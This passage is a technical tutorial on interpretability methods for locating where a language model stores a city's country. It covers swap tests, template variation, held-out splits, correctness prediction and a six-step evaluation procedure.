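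For cities, this suggests adding more source cities before more pairs. A set of 10,000 pairs uses each source city 100 times if there are 100 training cities, but 25 times if there are 400. The benefit may differ, though, because the model has to recall a city's country, while the prompt gives the position of an option. Researchers should include cities of different sizes and regions, and several cities from each training country.

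Templates should vary in the text before the city's name, because only that text changes the activation there. A useful set would include plain sentences, JSON records, prompts with different solved examples, and Wikipedia sentences as sources.

The effect of a new template can also depend on whether it is used for the base or the source prompt. Muratore and Mathis trained features on multiple-choice questions with letter labels, then tested them without retraining on questions with digit labels. With a digit-labelled source and a letter-labelled base, the swap transferred the position in 92.4% to 95.8% of pairs. With a digit-labelled base, it did so in only 45.3% to 49.3%, although the model answers 95.0% of such questions correctly. DAS gave similar results.

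So the position was present in the new format, but the model didn't use that feature alone to answer. A combined score would have hidden this. For cities, researchers can test new templates separately as source prompts and as base prompts. If the test fails only with new base templates, the problem is probably in how later tokens use the feature, not in how the model represents the source city.

### Predicting when the model will be right

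A feature that generalises should also help predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, the 2025 paper with the misleading examples about Suriname, tests this by predicting whether the model will answer correctly. Its tasks include manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions.

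The paper uses located features to predict whether a model's answer is correct, and it tests two methods. Counterfactual simulation uses swaps to check whether the model computes the expected variables on a given prompt. If it does, the answer is more likely to be correct. Value probing uses a classifier to predict correctness from the values of those variables. On prompts that differed from the ones used to fit the predictors, both methods predicted correctness better than methods that use features without regard to their causal role.

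Features that have passed a swap test are preferable. A feature that the model uses to produce the answer is more likely to stay informative when the prompts change than one that merely correlates with correct answers in the training prompts, because that correlation may not hold in new prompts.

A feature that predicts whether the model will answer correctly may not transfer an attribute when it is swapped. For example, a country feature might take an unusual value after the Suriname examples, and a classifier could use that value to predict a wrong answer, even if swapping the feature no longer changed the country. To support a claim about where the concept is located, researchers would also have to run the swaps in the unfamiliar prompts.

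### A procedure for testing a location

For a claim about where a model stores a city's country, these choices lead to the following procedure:

1. **Choose the split to fit the claim.** Divide both cities and templates into training, development and test sets. Hold out whole countries if the claim covers countries that were never an answer in training. Keep templates with shared wording together, and remove test cities from the solved examples.
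2. **Fix the layer, token and size on the development set.** Use new cities in new templates for this, and compare Cause and Iso separately. Don't change these settings after scoring the test set.
3. **Train on varied pairs.** Fit DAS and MDAS to the same pairs, using as many source cities as possible. Repeat each search with several seeds. A mask over neurons is a cheap comparison.
4. **Fill the four cells.** Score familiar and new cities in familiar and new templates, with the do-nothing level for each cell. At the 20 seconds per 1,000 pairs that Huang and colleagues report, scoring 5,000 pairs in every cell takes about seven minutes per feature.
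5. **Run the controls.** Swap random subspaces of the same size, refit the feature with shuffled countries, and refit it with consistently renamed countries.
6. **Word the claim to match what was held out.** If the feature works for new French cities but other French cities were in training, the claim is that it carries the country "for new cities in familiar countries". If all the templates were familiar, the claim should name them or describe their format. "The model stores the country here" needs good scores on new countries and new templates together, well above those of the controls.
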